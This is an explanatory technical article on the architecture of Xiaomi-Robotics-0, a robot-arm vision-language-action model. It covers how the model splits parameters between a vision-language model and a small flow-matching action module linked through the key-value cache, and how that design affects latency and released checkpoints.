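# The Mixture-of-Transformers Architecture of Xiaomi-Robotics-0

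## What Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is and what it must do

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is a neural network that controls robot arms. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of consumer electronics and electric cars, released it on 12 February 2026 for anyone to download. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images, an instruction in words and usually the robot's state, and outputs robot actions. Its 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are split between two networks. The larger is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Xiaomi built it by further training Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The smaller network, the action module, generates the movements. Xiaomi has since released a successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

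### One control cycle

The robot in Xiaomi's own tests has two arms, each with six degrees of freedom. The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo, He et al., 2026) describes three cameras: one on each wrist for close-up views, and a separate one for the whole scene. In each control cycle, the software collects a picture from each camera, the current joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the towel". The model turns these into one second of motion for both arms. The robot carries out some or all of that motion, and the cycle repeats with new pictures.

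The robot's proprioceptive state, its measurements of its own body, consists of the positions of its joints and grippers. Cameras and joint sensors report at different times, so the software uses a common clock of 30 ticks per second and takes each sensor's measurement closest in time to each tick.

The model outputs an action chunk, a sequence of consecutive future actions predicted all at once. On the real robot, a chunk has 30 steps. If each step holds six values per arm and one per gripper, that makes 14 numbers per step and 420 per chunk. In the technical report's notation, the model produces the chunk $a_{t:t+T}$ from the images $o_t$, the instruction $l$ and the state $s_t$, with $T = 30$. All the images carry the same time index $t$. The model receives no earlier frames, so the current images must show whether the robot has already folded the towel once.

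In Cai and colleagues' towel-folding task, the robot picks a towel out of a tray, flattens it, folds it in half twice and lays it in a staging area. The cloth changes shape as the grippers handle it, and parts of it become hidden. Xiaomi's project page (2026) shows the robot flinging a towel with one hand to expose a hidden corner, and putting one towel back when two come out of the tray together. The second task is to take apart Lego structures and sort the bricks into bins by colour. The robot must grasp precisely while both hands pull on the same object.

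Both tasks are measured mainly by throughput, the number of towels folded or bricks correctly sorted per minute, and a towel that takes longer than two minutes counts as a failure. Factory work also has time limits. Xiaomi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports that robots in its car factory loaded nuts for three hours in March 2026, with a success rate of 90.2%, on a production line whose fastest cycle was 76 seconds. The announcement does not name the model that ran those robots, so these results are not evidence about Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

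### Tokens, attention and the key-value cache

Both networks are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input, such as a word, part of a word, or a patch of an image. In the action module, each time step of the chunk has its own token, and the proprioceptive state has one too.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network transforms each token separately. After several layers, the token that began as the word "towel" can also carry information about where the towel is in the pictures.

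Attention works with three vectors, which the layer computes from each token by multiplying it with learned weights. The query serves as a search term, the key as a label to match against search terms, and the value as the content to pass on. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ it may look at, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

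$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. Suppose an action token attends to three image tokens, which show a towel corner, the table and the tray, and the scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the action token gets most of its information from the towel corner and the rest from the table and the tray.

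In a language model, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Its key and value therefore stay the same when more tokens follow, so the software can store them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache, or KV cache. A chatbot uses this cache to avoid processing the whole conversation again for every new token.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also uses the cache to connect its two networks. The VLM processes the images and the instruction and stores the resulting keys and values in the cache. The action module, which handles the proprioceptive state and the actions, then attends to them with its own queries. It needs several passes to produce a chunk but reuses the same cache in each, so the VLM runs only once per chunk. This design is a mixture-of-transformers (MoT), in which different kinds of token pass through different transformer weights but are connected by attention. In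 the finished model, information flows only from the VLM to the action module, so the VLM receives neither the joint positions nor the planned motion.

Xiaomi's publicity loosely compares the two parts to a brain and a cerebellum, the region at the back of the human brain that coordinates movement, and GizChina's *From smartphones to robots* repeats the comparison. The "brain" is the VLM and the "cerebellum" is the action module, which press coverage also calls the "Action Expert". The action module is a diffusion transformer (DiT), a transformer trained to turn random noise into data step by step. Both networks run for every chunk, and Gizmochina notes that key-value features pass between them rather than language tokens. The comparison could therefore mislead if it suggests a brain that deliberates only now and then and gives orders in words.

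### A slow model on a fast robot

A VLM with billions of parameters is useful for controlling a robot arm because it has learned from a very large number of pictures and texts what objects look like and what people call them. Robot recordings alone cover far less of the world. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes the VLM as handling ambiguous instructions and spatial reasoning.

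Xiaomi's two real-robot tasks require little of the VLM's language ability. Cai and colleagues tuned the model for 40,000 steps on Lego and 80,000 on towels, apparently in separate runs. The instruction "fold the towel" gives very little information to a model tuned only on towels. The VLM mainly needs vision for these tasks, to find the towel's corner, notice a second towel, and tell a red brick from a blue one.

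The network's large size makes it slow to run. Xiaomi's model takes 80 milliseconds to turn inputs into output on a high-end consumer graphics card, a delay called the inference latency. At 30 steps per second, the robot needs a new command every 33 milliseconds, so if the model computed commands one at a time, two steps would pass before each one arrived.

Action chunks remove most of the time pressure, since a single computation yields a full second of commands. But the last command in a chunk is based on images that are almost a second old when the robot carries it out, and a towel can slip out of a gripper in less time than that. The robot should therefore carry out only the first part of a chunk before the model computes the next one from new images. Making this part shorter keeps the information fresher, but requires more frequent computation and creates more joins between chunks.

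Under synchronous execution, the robot stands still while the model computes the next chunk of actions, and these pauses reduce throughput. Under asynchronous execution, it keeps moving through the current chunk while the model computes, but the new chunk may start from a slightly different plan, such as one in which the left gripper approaches the towel from the other side. Cai and colleagues warn that such inconsistencies produce jerky motion and can carry the robot into situations unlike those in its training data, where the model's predictions become less reliable.

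A smaller model would shorten the delay but might lose some of the knowledge that made a VLM attractive. Xiaomi kept the large network but runs it only once per chunk, and uses the small one for the repeated steps that generate motion. This reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it, so the company also had to change how it trains and runs the model.

### What Xiaomi released

Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, announced the model on the social network Weibo on 12 February 2026, according to Gasgoo. The first release contained checkpoints, which are saved sets of trained weights, and inference code, the software for running them. Mixpeek's catalogue entry *Xiaomi-Robotics-0-Pretrain* lists the pre-trained weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use, change and sell the work if they keep the licence and copyright notices.

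As of 1 May 2026, Xiaomi listed six checkpoints on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. One is the pre-trained model, which was trained on many robots and tasks and is the starting point for anyone with their own robot. Xiaomi tuned the other five for three simulation benchmarks. LIBERO tests a single simulated arm on four sets of manipulation tasks. CALVIN tests whether a simulated arm can complete five instructions in a row. SimplerEnv takes models trained on recordings of real robots and tests them in simulated copies of the scenes.

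| Checkpoint | Training data for the tuning | Steps per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Successful demonstrations from all four task sets | 10 |
| CALVIN ABC→D | Simulated environments A, B and C; the test takes place in D | 10 |
| CALVIN ABCD→D | All four environments; the test takes place in D | 10 |
| SimplerEnv Google Robot | Fractal, a set of real recordings from Google's RT-1 project | 4 |
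| SimplerEnv WidowX | Bridge, a set of real recordings from a WidowX arm | 4 |

The tuned checkpoints predict 4 or 10 steps at a time (last column), while the model that folded towels predicts 30. Each tuned checkpoint is also set up for the robot and cameras of its own benchmark, so anyone who downloads one will not get a ready-made controller for a two-armed robot.

At first, outsiders could run the model but had no official code for adapting it to a new robot. On 27 April 2026, Xiaomi published its full pipeline for post-training, the company's name for adapting the pre-trained model to one robot's data. Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* lists the pipeline's contents as data processing, training methodology and inference code. To accompany the release, Xiaomi post-trained the model to put earbuds into their charging case, using 20 hours of data,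 an amount within reach of a small laboratory. Xiaomi showed the robot filling three cases in a row without a failure, which is too small a sample to give a success rate.

Xiaomi appears not to have released the robot data it recorded itself. People steered the arms remotely to record 338 hours of Lego disassembly and 400 hours of towel folding. Xiaomi's Hugging Face page showed no public datasets on 1 May, after the second release, and the list in the results announcement includes code and methods but no recordings.

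The missing part is large. Cai and colleagues report that their whole robot dataset contains about 200 million time steps, drawn partly from public collections such as DROID. If Xiaomi's 738 hours entered training at 30 steps per second, they account for about 80 million of those steps, or two-fifths.

The Hugging Face list contained no checkpoint tuned for the towel or Lego tasks, and neither release announcement mentions code for pre-training. An outside team can rerun the simulation tests with Xiaomi's weights and adapt the pre-trained model to its own robot. But to repeat the towel and Lego experiments, it would first have to build a similar two-armed robot and record its own demonstrations.

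## Dividing 4.7 billion parameters between two transformers

Xiaomi gives the model's total size but not the split between the VLM and the action module. The VLM probably has about 4.4 billion parameters and the action module a little under 0.3 billion, or 6% of the total. This estimate is based on a table that Xiaomi published in July 2026, five months after the model's release.

### Working out the split

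The table appears in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the technical report on the successor model. One version of the successor uses a Qwen3-VL model with 36 layers and a width of 2,560, which means that each token is a list of 2,560 numbers. Those are the dimensions of Qwen3-VL-4B, the VLM in Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and Xiaomi counts 4.4 billion parameters in it. Subtracting that from 4.7 billion leaves 0.3 billion. (The "4B" in Qwen's name is a loose label. Anyone who took it literally would credit the action module with 0.7 billion parameters, more than twice too many.)

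Because both numbers are rounded, the true remainder could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 billion parameters. Two of the three totals in Xiaomi's table also exceed the sum of their parts by 0.1 to 0.2 billion.

The same table allows a better check. Two versions of the successor have action modules that are 1,024 wide, but one has 28 layers and 470 million parameters, while the other has 36 layers and 604 million. The eight extra layers add 134 million parameters, or about 16.8 million each, so layers account for almost all of the parameters in both modules. The action module in Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has 16 layers. At 16.8 million each, they hold about 268 million parameters, bringing the model's total to 4.67 billion, which rounds to the published 4.7 billion.

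This assumes that the older module is also 1,024 wide, which Xiaomi has not stated. A slightly wider module would still fit within the 4.7 billion total, but one twice as wide would not. The successor's largest version has a module of that width, with about 42 million parameters per layer, and 16 such layers would bring the total to 5.1 billion. Xiaomi's Hugging Face page rounds every checkpoint to "5B", which is too imprecise to determine the width, but anyone who downloads the weights can read it from the shapes of the matrices.

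The VLM's 4.4 billion parameters are split among three components, which the Qwen team describes in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A vision encoder converts patches of each image into lists of numbers. A small merger network compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one token, and a language model processes these tokens together with the words. The merger matters for robot control because it cuts the number of image tokens to a quarter, so the language model has less to process and the action module has less to attend to.

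### The original mixture-of-transformers

Liang, Yu and colleagues at Stanford and Meta introduced the term mixture-of-transformers in *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024), a paper on models that take in and produce text, images and speech. Researchers call these kinds of data modalities.

An ordinary transformer passes every token through the same weights. In such a model, Liang and colleagues found that text, image and speech tokens occupied separate regions of the internal space in both early and late layers. The modalities also had conflicting training dynamics. The researchers therefore gave each modality its own weights and connected the modalities through attention.

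Suppose token $i$ is the list of numbers $x_i$ and belongs to modality $m_i$. The layer computes the token's query, key and value with that modality's matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q^{m_i}, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K^{m_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V^{m_i}$$

Attention then runs over the whole sequence, whichever matrices produced the keys and values. The layer compares the word "towel", whose query comes from the text matrices, with a picture of a towel, whose keys come from the image matrices, in the usual way, so training has to make the two sets of matrices compatible. After attention, each token passes through its own modality's output projection, normalisation (which keeps the numbers in a steady range) and feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately.

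Each token passes through only one set of weights, so it requires as many arithmetic operations as it would in an ordinary, or "dense", transformer the size of that one set. The model needs more memory because it stores a separate set of weights for each modality.

Its advantage was in training. A text-and-image model that used as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter dense model matched that model's performance with 55.8% of the training computation. When Liang and colleagues added speech, the model matched the dense model's speech performance with 37.2% of the computation. In a third set-up, the model learned text by predicting the next token and images by removing noise, a combination fairly close to Xiaomi's. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the dense model's image results with about a third of the computation. The savings in training time on Nvidia A100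 processors were smaller. The model reached the dense model's image quality in 47.2% of the time and its text quality in 75.6%.

### Fixed assignment and learned routing

Mixture-of-transformers is easily confused with mixture-of-experts, an older and more common design. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that learns during training which of them should process each token. Developers don't assign each expert a role in advance. Routers often send too many tokens to a few experts, so developers add balancing mechanisms, and training can become unstable.

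A mixture-of-transformers assigns tokens to weights by a fixed rule based on modality, so image tokens always go to the image weights. Each modality has its own attention and normalisation weights as well as its own feed-forward networks. Liang and colleagues compared their design with a four-expert model that stored more weights. The four-expert model did worse, especially on images and speech, so extra storage alone doesn't explain the gains.

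Because fixed assignment determines in advance which weights each token will need, a robot's software can also run the two sets at different times and a different number of times. Xiaomi's arrangement depends on this, since it makes one pass through the VLM and several through the action module.

The two designs can be combined. Liang and colleagues put a four-expert network inside the text half of their model, which improved its text results without harming its images. In robotics, *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes an action module with a router that picks experts for each action token. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 appears to have no router, and the "Action Expert" in the press coverage isn't an expert in this sense. Qwen3-VL comes in mixture-of-experts versions, the largest of which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, but the 4B version is dense.

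### Does Xiaomi's model fit the label?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 partly follows the Mixture-of-Transformers design of Liang and colleagues, which uses separate weights for images and text and joins them through attention. Xiaomi's model also joins separate weights through attention, but its images and text share the language model's weights, and only the robot's state and actions get their own.

The VLM has 36 layers and a width of 2,560, while the second transformer has 16 layers and a width of probably 1,024. In the original Mixture-of-Transformers, the networks for all modalities are the same size. Text tokens there can also attend to earlier images, and image tokens to earlier text, whereas in Xiaomi's model no information flows from the second transformer back to the VLM.

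Training differs too. Liang and colleagues trained all the weights together from scratch. Xiaomi started from Alibaba's finished VLM, trained it further, froze it, and then trained the action module from scratch. It unfroze the VLM only in post-training.

Other researchers have also used the term loosely. *One View, One Action* (2026) applies it to several models, including one that connects a frozen language model to an image generator. Another is a robot model called Motus, which has three sets of weights, for visual understanding, video and action. *DriveWLA* (2026) describes a driving model "inspired by" the architecture, in which the part that plans the car's path attends to the other two parts, but they do not attend to it.

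The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition for robot models, in which a mixture-of-transformers has an action module that is narrower than the VLM but equally deep. Each layer of the action module attends to the keys and values of the matching VLM layer. The survey contrasts this design with a separate diffusion transformer, which takes the VLM's output as an external input and can have any depth. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 falls between the two because its action module attends to keys and values from the VLM's own layers, but only the last 16. The successor, whose two parts have equal depth, meets the stricter definition.

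The Mixture-of-Transformers label is a fair guide to how a model's parts connect, but a poor guide to how much compute training will take. The 55.8% figure comes from networks of equal size trained together from scratch, and Xiaomi's experiments don't test whether a similar saving applies to a small module attached to an already trained VLM.

### One network, two equal networks, or a large one and a small one

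One way to have a VLM handle everything, including actions, is to turn each action value into a token and have the VLM generate the tokens one after another, as a chatbot generates words. Early robot models did this, but it is slow, because a chunk of 420 values would take 420 passes through the network unless it were compressed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* also points to a loss of precision, because the method rounds each movement to the nearest value in a fixed vocabulary.

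A VLM can also predict the whole chunk in a single pass. Xiaomi trained its VLM to do this in the first stage of pre-training, but the finished model uses a separate module instead. The size of that module is important because it has to run five times per chunk.

A rough count shows why. Passing one token through a network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. If the VLM has $P_V$ parameters and processes $N_V$ tokens once, and the action module has $P_A$ parameters and processes $N_A$ tokens $K$ times, one chunk costs about

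$$C \approx 2 P_V N_V + 2 K P_A N_A$$

In Xiaomi's model, $K$ is 5 and $N_A$ is 32, made up of thirty action tokens, one token for the robot's state and one auxiliary token that stabilizes attention. The number of VLM tokens depends on the size of the camera images. If it is 300, the VLM needs about 2.6 trillion operations. The five passes handle 160 tokens in total, so a network of the VLM's size would add 1.4 trillion operations, more than half of what the VLM itself needs. Xiaomi's small module adds less than 0.1 trillion.

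Besides doing the arithmetic, each pass has to load the network's weights from the graphics card's memory. With only 32 tokens to process, loading takes longer than calculating. The table below assumes two bytes per parameter and that the VLM's results stay in the cache.

| Design | Parameters stored | Operations per chunk | Weights loaded per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for everything | 4.4 billion | 4.0 trillion | 53 GB |
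| Two equal networks | 8.8 billion | 4.0 trillion | 53 GB |
| Large VLM, small action module | 4.7 billion | 2.7 trillion | 11.5 GB |

Xiaomi ran its tests on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer card that can load roughly 1,000 GB per second. At that rate, loading alone would take at least 53 milliseconds in the first two designs and about 12 in the third. The 41-millisecond difference is longer than one of the robot's 33-millisecond control steps. These figures are lower limits. Xiaomi measured 80 milliseconds for the real model, so much of that time must go to other work.

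Without the cache, the software would have to reprocess the images and the instruction in every pass. A single network would then need almost 15 trillion operations per chunk.

Two networks of equal size use twice the memory of one and are no faster. They make more sense for the models Liang and colleagues built, which had to generate whole images as well as text, than for a robot, whose action chunks are far smaller outputs.

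Cutting a model's parameters doesn't shorten its delay by the same proportion, though. *MambaAct* (2026) reports a robot model that keeps only some of the VLM's layers and shrinks by 22%, from 2.96 to 2.30 billion parameters. Its delay on a newer Nvidia card fell by only 11%, from 83 to 74 milliseconds.

### How small the action module can be

Designers disagree widely about how large the action module should be. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) compiled the sizes of action modules in published robot models in *Freeze, Share, Shrink*. The table adds Xiaomi's estimated split and shows each module's share of the two parts' combined size.

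| Robot model | VLM | Action module | Module's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT, largest version | 7 billion | 308 million | 4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (estimate) | 4.4 billion | 268 million | 6% |
| π0 | 3 billion | 300 million | 9% |
| π0.6 | 4 billion | 860 million | 18% |
| SmolVLA | 350 million | 100 million | 22% |
| DexVLA | 2 billion | 1 billion | 33% |
| GR00T N1 | 1.3 billion | 860 million | 40% |

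Xiaomi's module holds a small share of the model's parameters, but it is close to π0's in absolute size. Zhou and colleagues suspect that most of these modules are larger than they need to be. The modules' designs come from image generators, and one such generator, Stable Diffusion, produces 16,384 values at a time. The robot controller in Zhou and colleagues' experiments produces 160, and neighbouring values are closely related because an arm can't jump from one place to another.

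To test the idea, they took Diffusion Policy, a robot controller without a VLM, and replaced its 244-million-parameter action network with a simple one of about 5 million. On two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the small network did as well as the large one or better.

This result doesn't show that Xiaomi could shrink its module fiftyfold. Zhou and colleagues tested no model with a VLM, and another of their experiments suggests why the result might not carry over. They trained action networks on arm movements without images, then froze them and trained only the surrounding parts on the tasks. When image information entered by scaling and shifting the network's internal values, success on one set of tasks barely changed, from 63.6% to 62.2%. When it entered through attention, success fell from 60.4% to 19.4%. With attention, the action network's own weights have to learn which visual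 information to pick out, which they can't do while frozen.

Xiaomi's module gets its visual information by attending to the VLM's cache, so some of its 268 million parameters must be used to find the towel's corner there. The 5-million-parameter network didn't have to do this in the same way.

Tests on models that do have a VLM have given mixed results. *SmolVLA* (2025), which describes a small open robot model, reports that an action module three-quarters as wide as the VLM gave a good balance between performance and efficiency. Xiaomi's action module is probably two-fifths as wide as its VLM, but that VLM is so much larger than SmolVLA's that the module may still be wider than SmolVLA's. *MambaAct* later replaced SmolVLA's action module with a different type of network that had a third fewer parameters, and average success rose. Zhou and colleagues, however, cite experiments with CogACT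 in which larger action modules brought disproportionate gains.

Xiaomi published no comparison of different module sizes for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. It chose 16 layers to reduce the delay, and this saves more time than the smaller parameter count alone would, because layers have to run one after another. Five passes through 16 layers take 80 sequential steps, compared with 180 for 36 layers. Xiaomi nevertheless gave the action module all 36 layers and 604 million parameters in the comparable version of the successor. By the estimate above, loading the extra weights adds only about 3 milliseconds per chunk, so most of the added delay from a larger module would come from its depth.

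## Turning the vision-language model's output into movement

After the vision-language model fills the cache, the 16-layer action module turns random numbers into one second of motion in five passes.

### What the VLM puts in the cache

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes DeepStack, a mechanism that takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the language model's first three layers. Earlier levels of a vision encoder tend to represent edges and textures, and later ones whole objects, so the image tokens can carry both. DeepStack doesn't increase the size of the cache because it adds these features to existing tokens instead of creating new ones.

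Each of the language model's 36 layers computes a key and a value for every token. The action module uses the keys and values from the last 16 layers (21 to 36). Each of these layers computes them from the previous layer's output, so the module never uses layer 36's own output, which a chatbot would turn into the next word.

The order of the tokens limits what information each one can contain. Cai and colleagues list the images before the instruction. If the software keeps that order, the image tokens can't attend to the instruction, so their cached entries are identical whether the instruction is "fold the towel" or "put the towel back". Only the instruction's tokens combine the task with the scene. The action module has to combine the task from the instruction's entries with exact positions from the images' entries.

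In the first step of pre-training, the VLM also received the proprioceptive state and extra tokens for predicting actions, but Xiaomi leaves both out when the action module is in use. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that performance got worse when the successor's action module could also attend to the VLM's action tokens. Xiaomi suspects that the module copied the VLM's predicted actions and so made less use of the images and the instruction.

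### How an action token attends to the cache

Every layer of the action module has its own weights for computing queries, keys and values. Layer $\ell$ of the module presumably uses the cache of VLM layer $\ell + 20$, so that the module's first layer goes with the VLM's twenty-first and its last with the thirty-sixth. The token for action $i$ computes a query $q_i$. The layer compares this query with the cached keys $k_j$ of all the VLM's tokens, a set written here as $\mathcal{C}$, and with the keys $k'_m$ of the module's own tokens up to and including $i$. The result is a weighted average of the values in both groups:

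$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\, v_j \;+\; \sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k'_m/\sqrt{d}}\, v'_m}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}} \;+\; \sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k'_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

In this attention formula for a mixture-of-transformers, an action token's weights for both groups add up to one, so more weight on neighbouring actions leaves less for the picture of the towel.

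For the formula to work, some dimensions of the two networks must match. Transformers run attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with smaller queries, keys and values. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the text models that Qwen3-VL builds on, lists 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads for the 4-billion-parameter model, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. Qwen's configuration file sets the head size $d$ to 128.

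The action module's queries must be 128 numbers long, like the cached keys, for the product $q_i \cdot k_j$ to be defined. The module also needs 8 key-value heads to match the cached ones, and its number of query heads must be a multiple of 8. Its width can differ from the VLM's 2,560. For example, a module 1,024 wide with 16 query heads would turn each token's 1,024 numbers into 16 queries of 128 numbers each.

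A designer could avoid these constraints by adding a layer that converts the VLM's output to another size, but there is a little evidence against doing so. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) attached a 16-layer diffusion transformer to several VLMs and got better results without a layer that shrank the VLM's output. That transformer attended to the VLM's hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next) and computed its own keys and values from them, so the test isn't an exact comparison.

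The position encodings of the vision-language model and the action module also have to be compatible. Qwen3-VL encodes a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, and for image tokens the rotation angles depend on time, height and width. The cached key for a patch of towel therefore encodes where the patch is in the picture. The action module rotates its own queries and keys in a similar way, using each token's place in the sequence.

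The cache is small. One token needs a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of 8 heads in each of 16 layers:

$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 16 = 32{,}768 \text{ numbers}$$

At two bytes per number, the cache for the 16 layers takes up 64 KiB per token, or about 20 MB for the 300 tokens of images and instruction used in the estimate of computation above. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study of KV caches, counts 73,728 numbers per token for all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, which would take up 44 MB for the same 300 tokens.

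Each pass through the action module also loads about 540 MB of weights, so neither cache size affects the speed much.

### The action module's 32 inputs

The module receives its tokens in a fixed order: an attention sink, the proprioceptive state $s_t$, and then the 30 noisy actions from $\tilde{a}_t$ to $\tilde{a}_{t+29}$. Small networks convert the state and each noisy action into tokens of the module's width.

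The attention sink is a token that represents nothing in the outside world. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the head must still distribute its weight over some tokens and could mix in irrelevant information. During training, the model learns values for the sink that let it take this weight without doing harm. The sink comes first in the sequence so that every other token can attend to it.

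Some other models give the proprioceptive state to the VLM instead of the action module. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) compared the two approaches on 45 tasks. Giving the state to the VLM changed how the instruction's tokens attended to the images, while giving it to the action module did not change the VLM's processing and could only influence the actions directly.

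The comparison also measured how closely the correction produced by the state matched the correction the model needed. With only the current state, the score was 0.245 when the VLM received it and 0.079 when the action module did. Giving the action module eight successive states raised its score to 0.270. Xiaomi uses the lowest-scoring arrangement, in which the action module receives a single state. These scores describe what happens inside the model, not how often the robot succeeds. A practical advantage of Xiaomi's choice is that the VLM's inputs take the same form for every robot.

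Within the module, a causal mask lets each action attend to the sink, the state, itself and earlier actions, but not later ones. Each action also attends to the cache, so with 300 cached tokens, the first action attends to 303 tokens and the last to 332. Xiaomi chose this mask to reflect the order of the actions in time, and changes it in post-training for asynchronous execution.

The module updates all 30 actions together in each pass rather than generating them one after another. But the causal mask prevents the first action from adjusting to the thirtieth, so if the arm needs to swing wide now to reach a corner at a good angle later, the module has to infer this from the images and the state.

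Some exchange between actions seems useful. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which also builds on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, started from an action module whose tokens attended only to the VLM. Its developers added attention between the action tokens because they considered the mixing within a chunk too limited.

The module also has to know how noisy its inputs are, since it handles pure noise in the first pass and nearly finished actions in the last. It receives this information through adaptive normalisation. Ordinary normalisation ends by multiplying and shifting each token's numbers by fixed, learned amounts. In the adaptive version, a small network computes those amounts from the noise level $\tau$:

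$$\text{output} = \gamma(\tau) \odot \text{norm}(h) + \beta(\tau)$$

Here $h$ is the token and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. The same layer can then make large corrections at the start and small ones at the end. Scaling and shifting suit the noise level because it is a single number that applies to every action.

### From noise to an action

Xiaomi trains the action module by flow matching, which teaches a network the direction in which a noisy sample must move to become a real one. Training starts with a recorded action chunk $a$. The software draws a chunk of random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size from a normal distribution, picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 0.999, and mixes the two:

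$$\tilde{a}^{\tau} = \tau a + (1 - \tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and close to $\tau = 1$ it is almost the recorded action. As $\tau$ increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other. The derivative with respect to $\tau$ gives its velocity:

$$u = \frac{d\tilde{a}^{\tau}}{d\tau} = a - \varepsilon$$

The velocity is the same all along the line. The module receives the mixture and $\tau$, together with the state and the VLM's cache, and outputs an estimate $v_\theta$ of this velocity. Training adjusts the module's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error:

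$$L(\theta) = \left\| v_\theta(o_t, l, s_t, \tilde{a}^{\tau}, \tau) - (a - \varepsilon) \right\|^2$$

Cai and colleagues write the target as a general function $u$, while *HiFi-UMI*, with the same mixing formula, writes out $a - \varepsilon$.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 uses a Beta distribution weighted towards noise, so noisier mixtures come up more often in training. The report on its successor gives that model's rule as $\tau = 0.999\,(1 - u')$, where $u'$ comes from a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution. Under this rule, about 65% of the training examples contain more noise than action. These examples are harder because the mixture reveals little about the action, so the module has to rely on the images, the instruction and the state.

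To generate a chunk, the software starts with noise at $\tau = 0$ and applies the module five times. Each time, it moves every number in the chunk a fifth of the way along the estimated velocity:

$$a^{\tau + 0.2} = a^{\tau} + 0.2\, v_\theta$$

If the correct value for one joint at one time step is $a = 0.6$ and the starting noise is $\varepsilon = -1.0$, the true velocity is $0.6 - (-1.0) = 1.6$. Each of the five steps therefore adds $1.6 / 5 = 0.32$, taking the value from −1.0 to −0.68, −0.36, −0.04, 0.28 and finally 0.60.

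A real network's estimate is imperfect and changes between steps. It would change even after perfect training, because the network's inputs don't determine which action lies at the end of the line. For example, a gripper can approach a towel from either side, so the joint might move to 0.6 in half of the demonstrations and to −0.6 in the other half. Many combinations of action and noise could have produced the same mixture, and the squared error is smallest when the network outputs their average velocity, weighted by how likely each combination is. The table shows the five steps of a perfectly trained network, starting from −1.0 in both cases.

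| Step | $\tau$ at the start | Velocity, one correct value (0.6) | Result | Velocity, two correct values (0.6 and −0.6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.60 | −0.68 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.60 | −0.36 | 0.89 | −0.62 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.60 | −0.04 | 0.64 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.60 | −0.56 | −0.60 |

When −0.6 and +0.6 are both correct, the first step moves toward their average, 0. Later mixtures contain less noise, so a value still well below zero makes −0.6 the more likely answer, and the velocity shrinks and then reverses. The joint ends at −0.6, a value operators demonstrated. Starting noise of +1.0 would have led to +0.6 instead.

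A single large step would have used only the first velocity and put the joint at 0. No one demonstrated that movement, and it might push the gripper straight into the towel. Several steps let the module settle on one option. They also let it correct some of its errors, because each step starts from the value the previous one reached. More steps take more time. *HiFi-UMI* uses eight, while Xiaomi uses five and did not publish a comparison of different step counts.

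The starting noise is different for every chunk, so the same images can lead to either approach, and consecutive chunks may follow different ones. To address this, Xiaomi gives the module the actions already committed for execution.

A network can also predict the clean action instead of the velocity. *ABot-M0* (2026), from a laboratory at the mapping service Amap, does this with a diffusion transformer. The two outputs are mathematically interchangeable, since $a - \varepsilon = (a - \tilde{a}^{\tau})/(1 - \tau)$, but one may be easier to learn. *ABot-M0* argues that velocities are harder to learn because they contain noise and so spread over the whole space of possible number sequences, while useful actions occupy a small, smooth part of it. On LIBERO, *ABot-M0* reports 98.6% success and Xiaomi 98.7%, so any advantage is too small to show there.

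### Tokens, regression or flow matching

*StarVLA* (2026), an open code library for robot models, offers four common ways to get actions out of a VLM. The VLM can generate actions as tokens, one after another. In regression, a small network predicts actions from the VLM's output in a single pass. The other two methods use flow matching, with an action module that receives either only the VLM's final output or, as in Xiaomi's model, information from many of the VLM's layers.

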